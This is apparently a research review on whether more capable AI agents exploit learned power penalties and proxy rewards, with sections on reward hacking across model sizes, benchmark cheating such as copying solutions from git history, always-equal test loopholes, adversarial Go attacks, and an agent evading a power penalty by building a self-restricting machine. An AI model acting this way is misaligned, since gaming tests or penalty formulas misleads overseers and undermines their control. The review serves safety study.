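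Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) studied the planning horizon through the discount factor γ in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. A planner looks roughly 1/(1−γ) steps ahead, which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. They fixed the reward function and counted the policies that could be optimal in some possible environment. At γ = 0 there is usually only one, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The set never shrinks as γ rises, and with γ close to 1 it usually contains at least A^(S−2) policies, where A is the number of actions and S is the number of states. With two actions and ten states, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

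A larger set gives the planner more chances to find a policy that looks good only because the model is wrong. Jiang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the loss from planning with a learned model is at most:

(γ₀ − γ) · R / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)) + (2R / (1 − γ)²) · √(ln(2SA·N/η) / 2n)

Here γ₀ is the discount factor that designers care about, R is the largest reward, n is the number of samples for each action in each state, N is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ, and η is the chance that the bound fails. The first term is the loss from being short-sighted, which falls as γ approaches γ₀. The second is the loss from errors in the model, which rises with γ. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the second term's first factor by 100, and offsetting that would take 10,000 times as much data, even if N stayed the same.

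Experiments in small random environments with ten states and two actions confirmed the pattern. As the planning horizon grew, the chosen policy's score in the learned model kept improving, while its score in the true environment improved and then declined. With more data, the best horizon became longer. These results support both the argument that stronger planners exploit errors more and the reply that better models let them plan further ahead safely.

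Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) replicated the result in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* and extended it to any restriction on which policies the planner can choose. They show that the loss is at most the value the planner gives up by considering only some policies, plus twice the largest gap between true and predicted value among those it considers. Allowing more policies can only reduce the first term and increase the second. The same reasoning applies to search breadth.

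These results are bounds on how bad the outcome can be, so a higher bound doesn't prove that the outcome will get worse. The bounds are also very loose. Arumugam and colleagues calculate that in the random environments, by the first bound, ignoring the future completely is best unless there are at least 50,000 samples of each transition. But in the experiments, an intermediate horizon worked best with 50 or fewer trajectories of ten steps each.

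Arumugam and colleagues also tried making the planner assume that some of its actions would be random. Moderate randomness helped in much the same way as a shorter horizon, probably because policies that exploit a model's errors often depend on precise actions. If such a policy needs ten exact actions in a row and each has a 10% chance of going wrong, it works only about 35% of the time.

Designers of a power penalty can set the planner's horizon separately from that of the auxiliary Q-functions. Shortening the planner's horizon makes power less attractive, because much of its benefit comes later. Shortening the Q-functions' horizon makes the penalty less sensitive to slow ways of gaining power. Combining a short planning horizon with long-horizon Q-functions might therefore be safest, although long-horizon values are also the hardest to learn.

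### How errors build up

A Q-value combines the next reward with an estimate of everything that follows, so errors carry over from one step to the previous one. If each step adds an error of at most e, the total error can reach e/(1−γ), which is 250 times the error at each step when γ = 0.996. In the earlier off-switch example, the true penalty for escaping shutdown was 1. An error of 0.005 per step could change a Q-value by 1.25, enough to hide that penalty. This is a worst case, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel, and so does any error shared by the action and the no-op.

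Errors in a world model can grow faster. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model has a 0.1% chance at each step of predicting the wrong state, after which its predictions are useless. The chance that it has gone wrong by step t is at most 0.001t, so the total discounted value error is at most 0.001 · γ/(1−γ)². That is 0.9% of the highest possible value with γ = 0.9, and 9.9% with γ = 0.99. The bound from Jiang and colleagues also contains (1−γ)² for this reason.

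Tests of single predictions may not show how quickly errors build up. *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (2026) tested 14 networks that replaced part of a physics simulation, with each network's output affecting its later inputs. Two networks trained in the same way differed by about 3% in held-out error, but the simulation failed after 56 steps with one and after 397 with the other.

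A planner can use different horizons in different states. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that learns how much error the model accumulates around each state and looks further ahead where the model is more accurate. The agent learned more efficiently than the methods it was compared with. A similar approach might help a penalized planner, as long as the planner can tell where its power estimates are unreliable.

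### Why long loopholes are hard to find

Although longer horizons create more loopholes, they can also make each one harder to find. Chang and colleagues use a chain of states to show how a search can fail even with a perfect model and value function. One particular action moves the agent forward and every other action leads to a dead end. If a planner samples m random plans of h steps, its chance of finding the one that stays on the chain follows the earlier blind-spot formula, with 1/Aʰ as the share of plans that work:

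1 − (1 − 1/Aʰ)ᵐ

With 10 possible actions per step and 1,000 samples, the chance of sampling one particular plan is about 63% for a three-step plan and one in ten million for a ten-step plan. To have a 63% chance at ten steps, the planner would need about ten billion samples. A loophole in a power penalty would be equally hard to find if exploiting it required ten exact actions.

This protection assumes that only one plan works. If the same share of plans works at every length, a longer horizon doesn't make random sampling less likely to find one. Guidance also makes the plan much easier to find. A policy that picks the right action half the time at each step would have about a 62% chance of finding the ten-step plan in 1,000 attempts. In Chang and colleagues' example, an agent could avoid the search by choosing the action with the highest value at each step.

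A long loophole is therefore easiest to find if every step towards it raises the proxy score, because a planner can then follow gradients or build on its best plans so far. A loophole that raises the score only after the last action is much harder to find. Gradients provide little help in that case, and they can also become extremely large or small over many steps. For example, if each step multiplies the effect of a small change by 1.1, the effect grows about 117-fold over 50 steps, while a factor of 0.9 shrinks it to about 0.5% of its original size.

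## Do more capable trained agents exploit a fixed proxy more?

Larger or longer-trained policies have exploited a fixed proxy more in some experiments, but about equally or less in others. The planners discussed so far search before they act. A trained policy does most of its searching during training, when it tries many actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that scored well. By the end of training, it may exploit the proxy without searching at all. Turner and colleagues trained the SafeLife policy this way against a frozen penalty network, but they didn't compare policies of different sizes.

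*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) assumes that exploitation gets worse as models get smarter. Its proposed explanation is that a reward compresses complicated human goals into a single number, so good and bad behaviour can receive the same score, and the bad behaviour is often easier to produce. Experiments that keep the proxy fixed only partly support this hypothesis.

### Nine flawed rewards in four simulations

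The best-known support comes from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for simulations of highway traffic, a COVID outbreak and insulin treatment, and for the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and measured the true reward. Their main measure of capability was the size of the agent's neural network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

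| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Did true reward fall as networks grew? | Was the fall abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | No | No |
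| COVID | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalizes shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Measures health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

Larger networks raised the proxy score and lowered the true score in five of the nine cases, and the true score fell suddenly in four of them. In the speed example, the agent controls cars that need to merge onto a highway. Agents with small networks merged the cars, which slowed the other traffic a little. Once the network exceeded a certain size, the agent stopped its cars and never merged them.

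As an invented example, suppose there are twenty cars and one of them is trying to merge. If merging slows all twenty from 20 to 18 metres per second, the average speed is 18. If the merging car stops instead, the other nineteen continue at 20 and the average is 19, which scores higher on the proxy. Over a kilometre, merging gives every car a commute of about 56 seconds. Stopping gives nineteen cars a commute of 50 seconds, but if the last one waits ten minutes before driving the same kilometre in 50 seconds, the average commute rises to 80 seconds.

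Pan and colleagues labelled 23 policies of various sizes for this proxy and judged seven problematic. The policy they trusted as an example of acceptable behaviour had a single layer of four units. Tests on agents that small would have given little warning of how larger ones would behave, much as tests on narrow searches can miss a rare blind spot.

The type of capability also mattered. In Riverraid, larger networks did no harm when the proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement, but longer training on a similar proxy first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Giving the traffic agent finer control, or the COVID agent more test results, lowered the true reward while the proxy score stayed about the same. These last two cases are less clearly exploitation, because the agents gained little or nothing on the proxy by behaving worse.

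Most of the proxies correlated strongly and positively with the true reward, even among trained agents. The exception was the speed proxy, which correlated negatively. A generally sensible proxy is therefore not enough to prevent this kind of failure.

Pan and colleagues wrote the proxies by hand and built the flaws into them, which is the main limit on applying their results to learned power estimates. For example, the larger insulin agents reduced patients' health risk, which their proxy rewarded, but used more insulin, which cost more. This resembles the flaw in the AUP formula that sets the penalty for escaping shutdown at only 1. More data would not correct either mistake. The results support the claim that more capable agents exploit a badly defined penalty, but they are weaker evidence about a well-defined penalty with errors in its learned values.

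### Larger language models against the same learned reward

Gao and colleagues found no such effect of size with a learned reward. They optimized language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same small reward model, and used a larger reward model to supply the true score. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher true score and gained less from optimization. But both policies' true scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and true score was almost the same for both. The result was similar when they used a much larger reward model as the proxy.

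This surprised Gao and colleagues, who had thought a larger policy might overoptimize sooner. One explanation they suggest is that a larger policy is better at imitating the human-written answers it learned from before optimization, but doesn't put more optimization pressure on the reward model. They tried only two policy sizes, so they may have missed a trend. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and warn that their findings may not extend to models that can.

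A more recent experiment gave a similar result. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain, and a fairly weak language model checked which of them each answer included. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the rubric items for which a policy had newly gained credit and counted how often three stronger models all agreed that it didn't deserve the credit.

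For all three policy sizes, the share of new credit that was undeserved started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points during training. The weak checker's final scores were similar for all three policies, but the stronger models scored the larger policies higher. The overall gap between proxy and true score was therefore smaller for the larger policies, even though a similar share of their new credit was undeserved.

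The largest policy's true score was highest when its training stopped at step 400, so it had not yet overoptimized. The smallest and middle policies trained slightly longer, to steps 475 and 450, but their true scores peaked much earlier, at steps 250 and 200.

### An earlier peak for the largest policy

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found a pattern that looks more like greater exploitation by larger policies. They trained policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories. A generative reward model, a language model that gives its judgement as text, picked the better story in each pair. This judge always had 4 billion parameters. The true score came from a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit users' votes.

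With a "thinking" judge, which writes out its reasoning before deciding, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached the highest true score, but its score began to decline at around step 130. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320, and the two smaller ones peaked near the end of the run, at around step 460. With a judge that gives only its answer, the early decline disappeared, and the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at step 450 and the 4-billion-parameter policy at step 420. With this judge, larger policies got higher true scores across all sizes.

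The decline under the thinking judge was large. Raychev and colleagues measured quality with Elo ratings, which predict how often one competitor will beat another. Between steps 320 and 460, the 4-billion-parameter policy's rating from the thinking judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its true rating fell from 803 to 501. With a fall of that size, the final version would win only about 15% of comparisons with the earlier one.

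Raychev and colleagues say that larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but warn that their results don't identify the cause or prove that a larger policy is inherently harmful. They ran each setting only once. They also trained the thinking judge and the answer-only judge differently, so something other than reasoning may have made the thinking judge easier to exploit. The 32-billion-parameter judge also gives only answers, so it may share some preferences with the answer-only judge.

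A larger policy might also change more in each training step and so reach the same amount of optimization sooner. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing policies at the same KL divergence, and their larger policy changed less per step than the smaller one. Comparing policies by number of steps could therefore make a larger policy look more or less exploitative than it is.

An earlier peak doesn't necessarily mean a worse outcome. If the designers could stop training when the true score peaks, they would prefer the 8-billion-parameter policy in both settings. But to find that point they need some measure of the true score, and they may not have one for a power penalty.

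### When the exploit is easy

Capability matters less if even a weak agent can find the exploit. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images. Their hand-written reward strongly favoured refusing, which any of the models could do. A much larger model then judged whether each answer was a case of reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without doing the intended task. The share of such answers fell as the trained models grew:

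| Parameters | Answers judged to be reward hacking |
|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% |

Larger models exploited this reward less often, but they were still not safe to train on it. After reinforcement learning, 54.9% of the largest model's answers were worse than its earlier answers to the same questions.

The effect of size also depended on the training algorithm. In a harsher test, Yao and colleagues gave a reward of 5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. As the models grew from 2 to 8 billion parameters, the rate of reward hacking stayed at 67–68% with the RLOO algorithm but fell from 67.2% to 45.5% with DAPO. All the models came from one family, so other families may behave differently.

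These results make more sense if we compare an exploit's score with the best score the agent can get honestly. Suppose a programming task has ten tests and an exploit passes all of them. An agent that can honestly pass five tests gains five more by exploiting, while one that can pass nine gains only one. So when both agents can find the exploit, the more capable one has less to gain from it. But a harder exploit may be one that only the more capable agent can find. Exploitation could therefore fall with capability when exploits are easy to find and rise when they are hard to find.

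*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports some evidence for both parts of this account. Language models trained on a fixed, exploitable reward began cheating at about the time the true reward stopped rising or began to fall. We would expect this if models turn to exploits when they run out of honest ways to improve, but where the true reward fell, cheating may have caused the fall. The trained models also cheated less on harder programming problems because, according to the paper, those problems are harder to cheat on successfully.

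Power penalties may be a less favourable case. Power helps with most tasks, so an agent that can gain power undetected may always be able to earn more reward than one that can't. The benefit of exploiting the penalty might therefore not shrink as the agent improves. A capable agent might still find a way to do its task well without gaining power, and it would then benefit little from an underestimated penalty.

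### Successive generations of models

Successive models from the same company provide another, less controlled comparison. A new model may be larger than the last, but it also has different training data and often different safety training. The evaluations below test finished models on tasks with exploitable graders, whereas the experiments above trained each policy against the proxy.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examines how models passed tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming problems taken from real software projects. In many cases the official solution was still in the project's git history, the record of past changes to its code, and a model could copy it. Luo and colleagues counted a pass as confirmed exploitation only if they found evidence that the model deliberately took a shortcut like this and that it affected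 the grade. The last column of the table adds other unearned passes, such as those where the tests accepted an incomplete solution. For each company, the comparison covers tasks that its models passed.

| Model | Tasks compared | Confirmed exploitation | All unearned passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% | 11% |
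| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2% | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% | 4% |

Exploitation rose steeply and then fell in both companies' models. The rise between the two Claude models may be larger than it looks, because Luo and colleagues gave Opus 4.7 three attempts at each task and Fable 5 only one, and counted a task as exploited if any passing attempt involved exploitation. The rise between the two GPT models looks smaller if we count all unearned passes, because GPT-5.1 Codex already had many that showed no sign of intent.

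The later fall is harder to interpret. A model that stops cheating on a task may fail it, and the task then drops out of the comparison. That effect explains only a small part of the change for the Claude models. On the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 had cheated on 24, or 67%, compared with 11% for Fable 5.1. Luo and colleagues still don't attribute the fall to better alignment. They used recorded test runs and didn't ensure that every model had the same access to the git history and the internet, so some models may have cheated less because they couldn't reach a solution to copy.

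Exploitation also depended heavily on the opportunity to cheat. On the other four benchmarks that Luo and colleagues examined, no model's rate of confirmed exploitation exceeded 13%. The high rates on SWE-Bench Pro therefore reflect an unusually easy exploit as well as the models' behaviour. For a power penalty, the equivalent would be a large error that is easy to reach.

*EvilGenie* (2025), an earlier benchmark, found the opposite trend, with Anthropic's reasoning models exploiting graders less as they became better at solving the problems. Its results don't rule out that the exploitation had only moved to harder problems, which would fit the idea that models cheat mostly when they can't succeed honestly. Together, *EvilGenie* and the later results suggest that there is no steady trend across model generations.

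### Ability and inclination

A model that doesn't exploit a grader may be unable to, or it may be able to but not inclined to. Capability mainly affects ability, while training can change both ability and inclination. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the tasks and never used an exploit, while GPT-4o completed 79.5% and used exploits 0.9% of the time. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest exploit rate, 13.9%. It seems unlikely that Opus 4.5 avoided exploits because it was unable to use them.

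*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-R1-Zero is DeepSeek-V3 with additional reinforcement learning, and that DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of only 0.6%. This suggests that the additional training made exploitation more likely, although it may have increased the model's ability to exploit as well as its inclination. The review draws no general conclusion about model size from the exploit rates of different models, because the models also differ in training, prompts and tasks.

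In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) separated ability from behaviour in a single model. They trained a 14-billion-parameter programming model on an incomplete set of tests with three loopholes. One loophole let a program return an object that Python treats as equal to any expected answer. The model's pass rate on these tests rose to 86%, while its pass rate on a complete set peaked at 49% and then fell to 12%. By the end, about 65% of its programs were exploits, meaning they passed at least 80% of the flawed tests but less than 10% of the complete ones.

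Beigi and colleagues measured ability by asking the model about a fixed set of exploits. They recorded how often it recognized that the program was wrong, predicted that the flawed tests would accept it and explained why. This score began to rise well before exploitation became common, and it helped predict how much the model would exploit later.

At step 180, when 40% of the model's programs were exploits, Beigi and colleagues switched one copy of the model to the complete tests. Exploitation fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, while the ability score stayed at about 73%. After 80 steps they switched back to the flawed tests, and exploitation returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The return may have been faster partly because the model still produced a few exploits for training to reinforce. But the result shows that a model that rarely exploits its grader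 can still retain the ability to do so.

When Beigi and colleagues closed two of the three loopholes, the model switched to the third, and between 49% and 61% of its programs soon exploited it. Critics of AUP predict a similar switch when designers block one loophole in a power penalty.

Training can also make a model more responsive to graders in general. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tests how far a model's behaviour shifts towards whatever it believes the grader rewards. On most tests, models trained to exploit rewards shifted further than the original models, which suggests the training changed their inclination and did not just teach them particular exploits.

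Low exploit rates in current language models are therefore limited evidence about agents trained with a power penalty. If the penalty misses some kinds of useful power, training rewards the agent each time it gains them, and this could create an inclination to exploit the penalty even in a model that began without one. A planner that always picks the highest-scoring plan can exploit the penalty without any such inclination.

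## Do more capable agents learn more accurate power estimates?

More capable agents probably learn more accurate power estimates, at least when the penalty uses the same world knowledge as the planner. This is the main reply to the argument that stronger planners exploit the penalty more. But an estimator can become more accurate on average and still make rare, severe errors, and learning can't correct a formula that measures the wrong thing.

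### Why foresight should help

To estimate how much an action changes an agent's power, or attainable utility, an estimator has to predict what the agent could achieve afterwards, including by means it may never use. Hard tasks require much the same foresight. For example, a robot that has to keep a factory supplied for a year needs to predict that a second warehouse would let it store more parts, and that it can't deliver anything while switched off. These facts also determine how much power it would gain from the warehouse or from disabling its off-switch.

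An agent also needs foresight to seek power as a means to its goals. A planner has a reason to disable its off-switch only if it can foresee the benefits, and that foresight gives it most of the information it needs to calculate the penalty. On this view, weak agents misjudge their power but can do little with it, and strong agents estimate it well. The danger arises when the planner foresees a benefit that the estimator misses, which is less likely if both use the same predictions.

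Some AUP researchers have suggested that a clean measure of impact might exist only for powerful agents. An estimator that predicts much worse than a person could miss the most consequential actions. They raised this as a reason for pessimism, presumably because designers would want the penalty to work on weaker agents first. But if they are right, the penalty should become more reliable as agents improve.

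### A theorem about general agents

The best theoretical support for the reply is *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), which also appeared as *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025). The paper proves that an agent must have learned how its environment works if it can achieve a wide enough range of goals.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and fixed rules, in which the agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one place and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

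Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The agent's choices then contain enough information to calculate an estimate P̂ with an error of at most:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

In the proof, the estimate comes from a series of choices given to the agent. Suppose a button opens a door 30% of the time. The agent succeeds if it steps left and the door then opens at most k times in 100 presses, or if it steps right and the door then opens more than k times. A competent agent steps right when k is 10 and left when k is 50, and it switches at around 30. An observer can therefore estimate how often the button works from the agent's first steps alone.

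The table shows the largest possible error for an outcome with a probability of 0.5.

| Goal depth (n) | 10% failure rate | 50% failure rate | 90% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 10,001 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.022 |

Deeper goals require a better model even if the agent often fails at them. When the failure rate δ is low and the goal depth n is high, the model's error shrinks faster than you would expect from the formula, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

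Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate world model is enough to find good policies for any well-defined objective, without further data about that objective. In principle, it is therefore also enough to calculate attainable utility for an auxiliary reward function not used in the agent's training, which is the claim the reply depends on.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose some actions at random and can't see the whole state, provided their failure rate is below 50%. It also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough for agents that don't randomize. The error then shrinks roughly as (log n)/n, where n is the depth. Ignoring constants, the error at a depth of 10,000 is about 0.001, compared with 0.01 for 1/√n.

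### How much the theorem guarantees

The guarantee is weak for rare outcomes. If an outcome has a probability of 0.001, an agent with a 10% failure rate and a goal depth of 101 could be wrong by 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself. Richens and colleagues conclude that an imperfect agent need not learn some rare transitions. These transitions could greatly affect power. If the rare outcome would raise attainable utility by 250, an error of 0.0047 changes the Q-value by about 1.2, enough to hide the penalty in the earlier off-switch example.

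Small errors also build up over long horizons. With a discount factor of 0.996, the earlier formula for a world model's accumulated error guarantees that a Q-value is within 1 of the truth only if each one-step prediction is wrong less than about 0.0016% of the time. The theorem's first bound guarantees that error rate only if the agent can handle goals with about two billion sub-goals. This is a worst case, but it means the theorem alone doesn't guarantee an accurate penalty.

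An experiment by Richens and colleagues is more encouraging. They trained agents on varying amounts of data from a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Agents with more data could handle deeper goals, and the average error of the world model recovered from their choices fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The average error was low even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. But the largest errors may matter more than the average for a power penalty, because a planner can seek them out.

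The length of the agent's tasks matters too. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent needs no world model to perform optimally on goals it must reach in a single step. Training on a wide variety of very short tasks could therefore produce a competent agent that can't predict its own power.

Time pressure may also weaken the result. When Cifuentes proves it for agents that can't see the whole state, he lets them take as long as they like to reach their goals. He warns that the result might be false if they also had to be quick. Discounting creates this pressure because it makes later rewards worth less.

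### Does the improvement reach the penalty?

The theorem proves that a general agent's policy contains a world model, but not that the agent plans with it, let alone that the penalty uses it. Whether better knowledge improves the penalty depends on how designers build the estimator.

An agent can calculate attainable utility by planning for each auxiliary reward function in its own world model, so any improvement to the model helps both the penalty and the planner. The AUP experiments instead used a frozen penalty network in SafeLife and auxiliary Q-values from a much simpler learner in the gridworlds. In both of these experimental setups, the agent can become more capable without the penalty becoming more accurate.

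Even a shared model may not contain the right information. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a world model needs to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose. MuZero is a strong example of this. He and colleagues explain that its training teaches the model to predict rewards, values and the results of its own search, but not what the agent will observe next.

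For example, if a delivery robot's route never depends on whether the control room is locked, a model that treats "locked" and "unlocked" as the same state can still predict the robot's task reward perfectly. But if the auxiliary reward is for reaching the control room, the model will give both states the same attainable utility, so the estimated penalty for unlocking the door will be zero.

Attainable utility is also the value of the best policy for the auxiliary reward, a policy the agent hardly ever follows. MuZero's model is least accurate for policies like this, which differ from the agent's own. He et al. found that planning still made the agents perform substantially better throughout training, so good performance on a task is weak evidence of an accurate power estimate.

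These findings don't contradict the theorem, because each MuZero agent learned one task and the theorem applies to agents that can achieve many different goals. The reply is more convincing for general-purpose agents than for specialists. Designers could train a specialist to predict its auxiliary rewards, but that takes extra training and improves accuracy only for the rewards they choose.

Another advantage of sharing a model is that the planner won't deliberately seek power that the model fails to predict, though it might still gain such power by accident. For example, if the model doesn't predict that an action would give the agent control of a computer network, the planner might take the action for its task reward, without a penalty for the power that comes with it. Once the agent controls the network, it may discover what it can do with it.

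### More power to estimate

As an agent improves, estimating how much it could achieve also becomes harder. AUP defines attainable utility as what the best possible policy could achieve, but a learned estimate reflects only the uses of power that the estimator can find. An estimator less capable than the planner will tend to miss options that the planner can use.

For example, an action might give an agent access to a company's computers. The best possible use of them would raise its attainable utility by 20, but a weak estimator finds only a use worth 2. With a penalty weight of 1, the estimated penalty is 2. A weak planner may be able to gain only 2 from the computers, so the mistake does little harm. A stronger planner that can gain 15 receives the same penalty of 2, so the same estimation error matters much more.

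The obvious remedy is to let the estimator use the same planner as the agent. This could take a lot of computation, because the planner has to calculate a separate value for each combination of action and auxiliary reward function. In the gridworlds, with five actions and 30 auxiliary functions, that would mean 150 values at each step. Designers might reduce the computation by giving the estimator a shallower search, but that would bring back the mismatch. Even with equal searches, it is unclear whether accuracy would improve quickly enough to outweigh the larger choice of plans available to a stronger planner.

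### Superhuman on average, beaten by an amateur's opponent

An estimator can be better than any human on average and still be badly wrong on inputs that an optimizer finds. Wang, Gleave and colleagues showed this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) with KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo uses a neural network to estimate its chance of winning from each position and improves these estimates with tree search. Wang and colleagues kept KataGo fixed and trained a second program, the adversary, to beat it, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

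| KataGo's search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 search steps. The adversary lost to human amateurs, but it beat KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detected the danger only one move before the capture. More search made its estimates more accurate, but it still lost most games with 10 million steps per move, which took over an hour.

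Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

KataGo's value estimate plays a similar role to a learned power estimate, and the adversary resembles a planner. Optimization pushes a planner with a power penalty towards plans whose power the estimator underestimates, even though the planner also has a task to do and isn't trying to defeat the estimator. Like the adversary, it could find these errors without being good at much else.

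KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions that arise in the attack. After this, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against a version using only 32 search steps. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it used a slightly different form of the attack to win 47% of games against the same version with 4,096 search steps.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first was a later version of KataGo with more of this training. The second alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. The third used a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the original type caused the vulnerability. The table shows how well newly trained adversaries did.

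| Defence | Search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| More training on attack positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, final adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The first two defences worked against the attacks used in training, but not against new ones. The final adversary of the nine rounds used only 26% as much computing power as the program it attacked, and the separately trained adversary used less than 5%. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the same ring. People found the variations equally easy to deal with, but the trained programs didn't generalize from one to the next. A December 2023 version of KataGo also had an unrelated weakness, giving away two stones for no reason.

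Greater accuracy and more search still made the attacks harder. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organization FAR.AI, one new adversary won 65% of games when the December 2023 version used 4,096 search steps but only 27% when it used 65,536. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute compared with finding a new one. They suggest that training on a large enough variety of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure.

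A power estimator would be harder to train this way. Every game of Go ends with a clear result, which shows when KataGo's estimate was wrong. But designers usually can't observe the true penalty of a plan, so they may not know which plans to add to the training data.

A more recent result suggests that the gap between ordinary and worst-case performance also appears outside Go. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), a study of a digital card game, agents that were closely matched against each other scored 28 points apart when each faced an opponent trained to exploit it. Each agent had only one such opponent, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

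### Errors that learning can't remove

KataGo's errors were mistaken predictions, which better training could in principle correct. A penalty can also fail because its formula doesn't measure what the designers care about. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on a term coined by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, distinguishes the two problems with three quantities:

- V is what the designers actually value.
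- T is the formal target they give the AI, which they hope matches V.
- U is the AI's current estimate of T.

For a power penalty, V can stand for the penalty the designers would want if they could measure the power that worries them. T is the penalty from the AUP formula with the correct Q-functions, and U is the penalty from the same formula with learned ones. If V is 10, T is 4 and U is 1 for some plan, better learning can raise the penalty from 1 to 4 but not to 10. The underestimate defined earlier covers only the gap between U and T.

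According to Arbital, U should approach T as an AI learns more, which removes one class of errors. The planner can still seek out plans for which T differs from V. The off-switch example has such a gap between T and V.

Better learning may even remove a safeguard. An agent that is unsure of U might avoid plans whose penalty it can't estimate well, and these might include many of the plans that the formula measures badly. Once the agent knows T precisely, it loses this reason for caution, although the gap between T and V is as large as before. Arbital's example is an AI that infers human values from human brains. While it is uncertain, it treats people's objections as evidence about what they value, but it ignores those objections after it has scanned a brain and is certain of its formal target.

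### Gaining power without raising the measurement

AUP's proponents have described how an agent might exploit the formula even with perfect estimates. In their example, the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step the agent remains active, so attainable utility measures its ability to survive. The agent is intelligent enough to calculate this value exactly. Survival seems a good proxy for power, since acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown both help an agent survive.

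The weakness is that the formula measures only what the agent could attain if it pursued survival. The agent could build a machine that restricts it whenever it starts to pursue survival for its own sake. If the agent's attainable survival reward was originally 100 and its new resources would raise that to 240, the machine could hold it at 100. The measured change is then zero, and the penalty is correct according to the formula. But the machine does nothing while the agent pursues its actual task, so the agent can use all of its new resources for that task.

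One proposed fix is to use the agent's own task reward as the auxiliary reward. The agent wants power because power helps with its task, so the penalty should apply when it becomes better able to do that task. Let V* be the most task reward that the agent could collect from a given state onwards. The revised penalty is:

λ · max(E[V* after a] − E[V* after ∅], 0) / (V* now − Q*(s, ∅))

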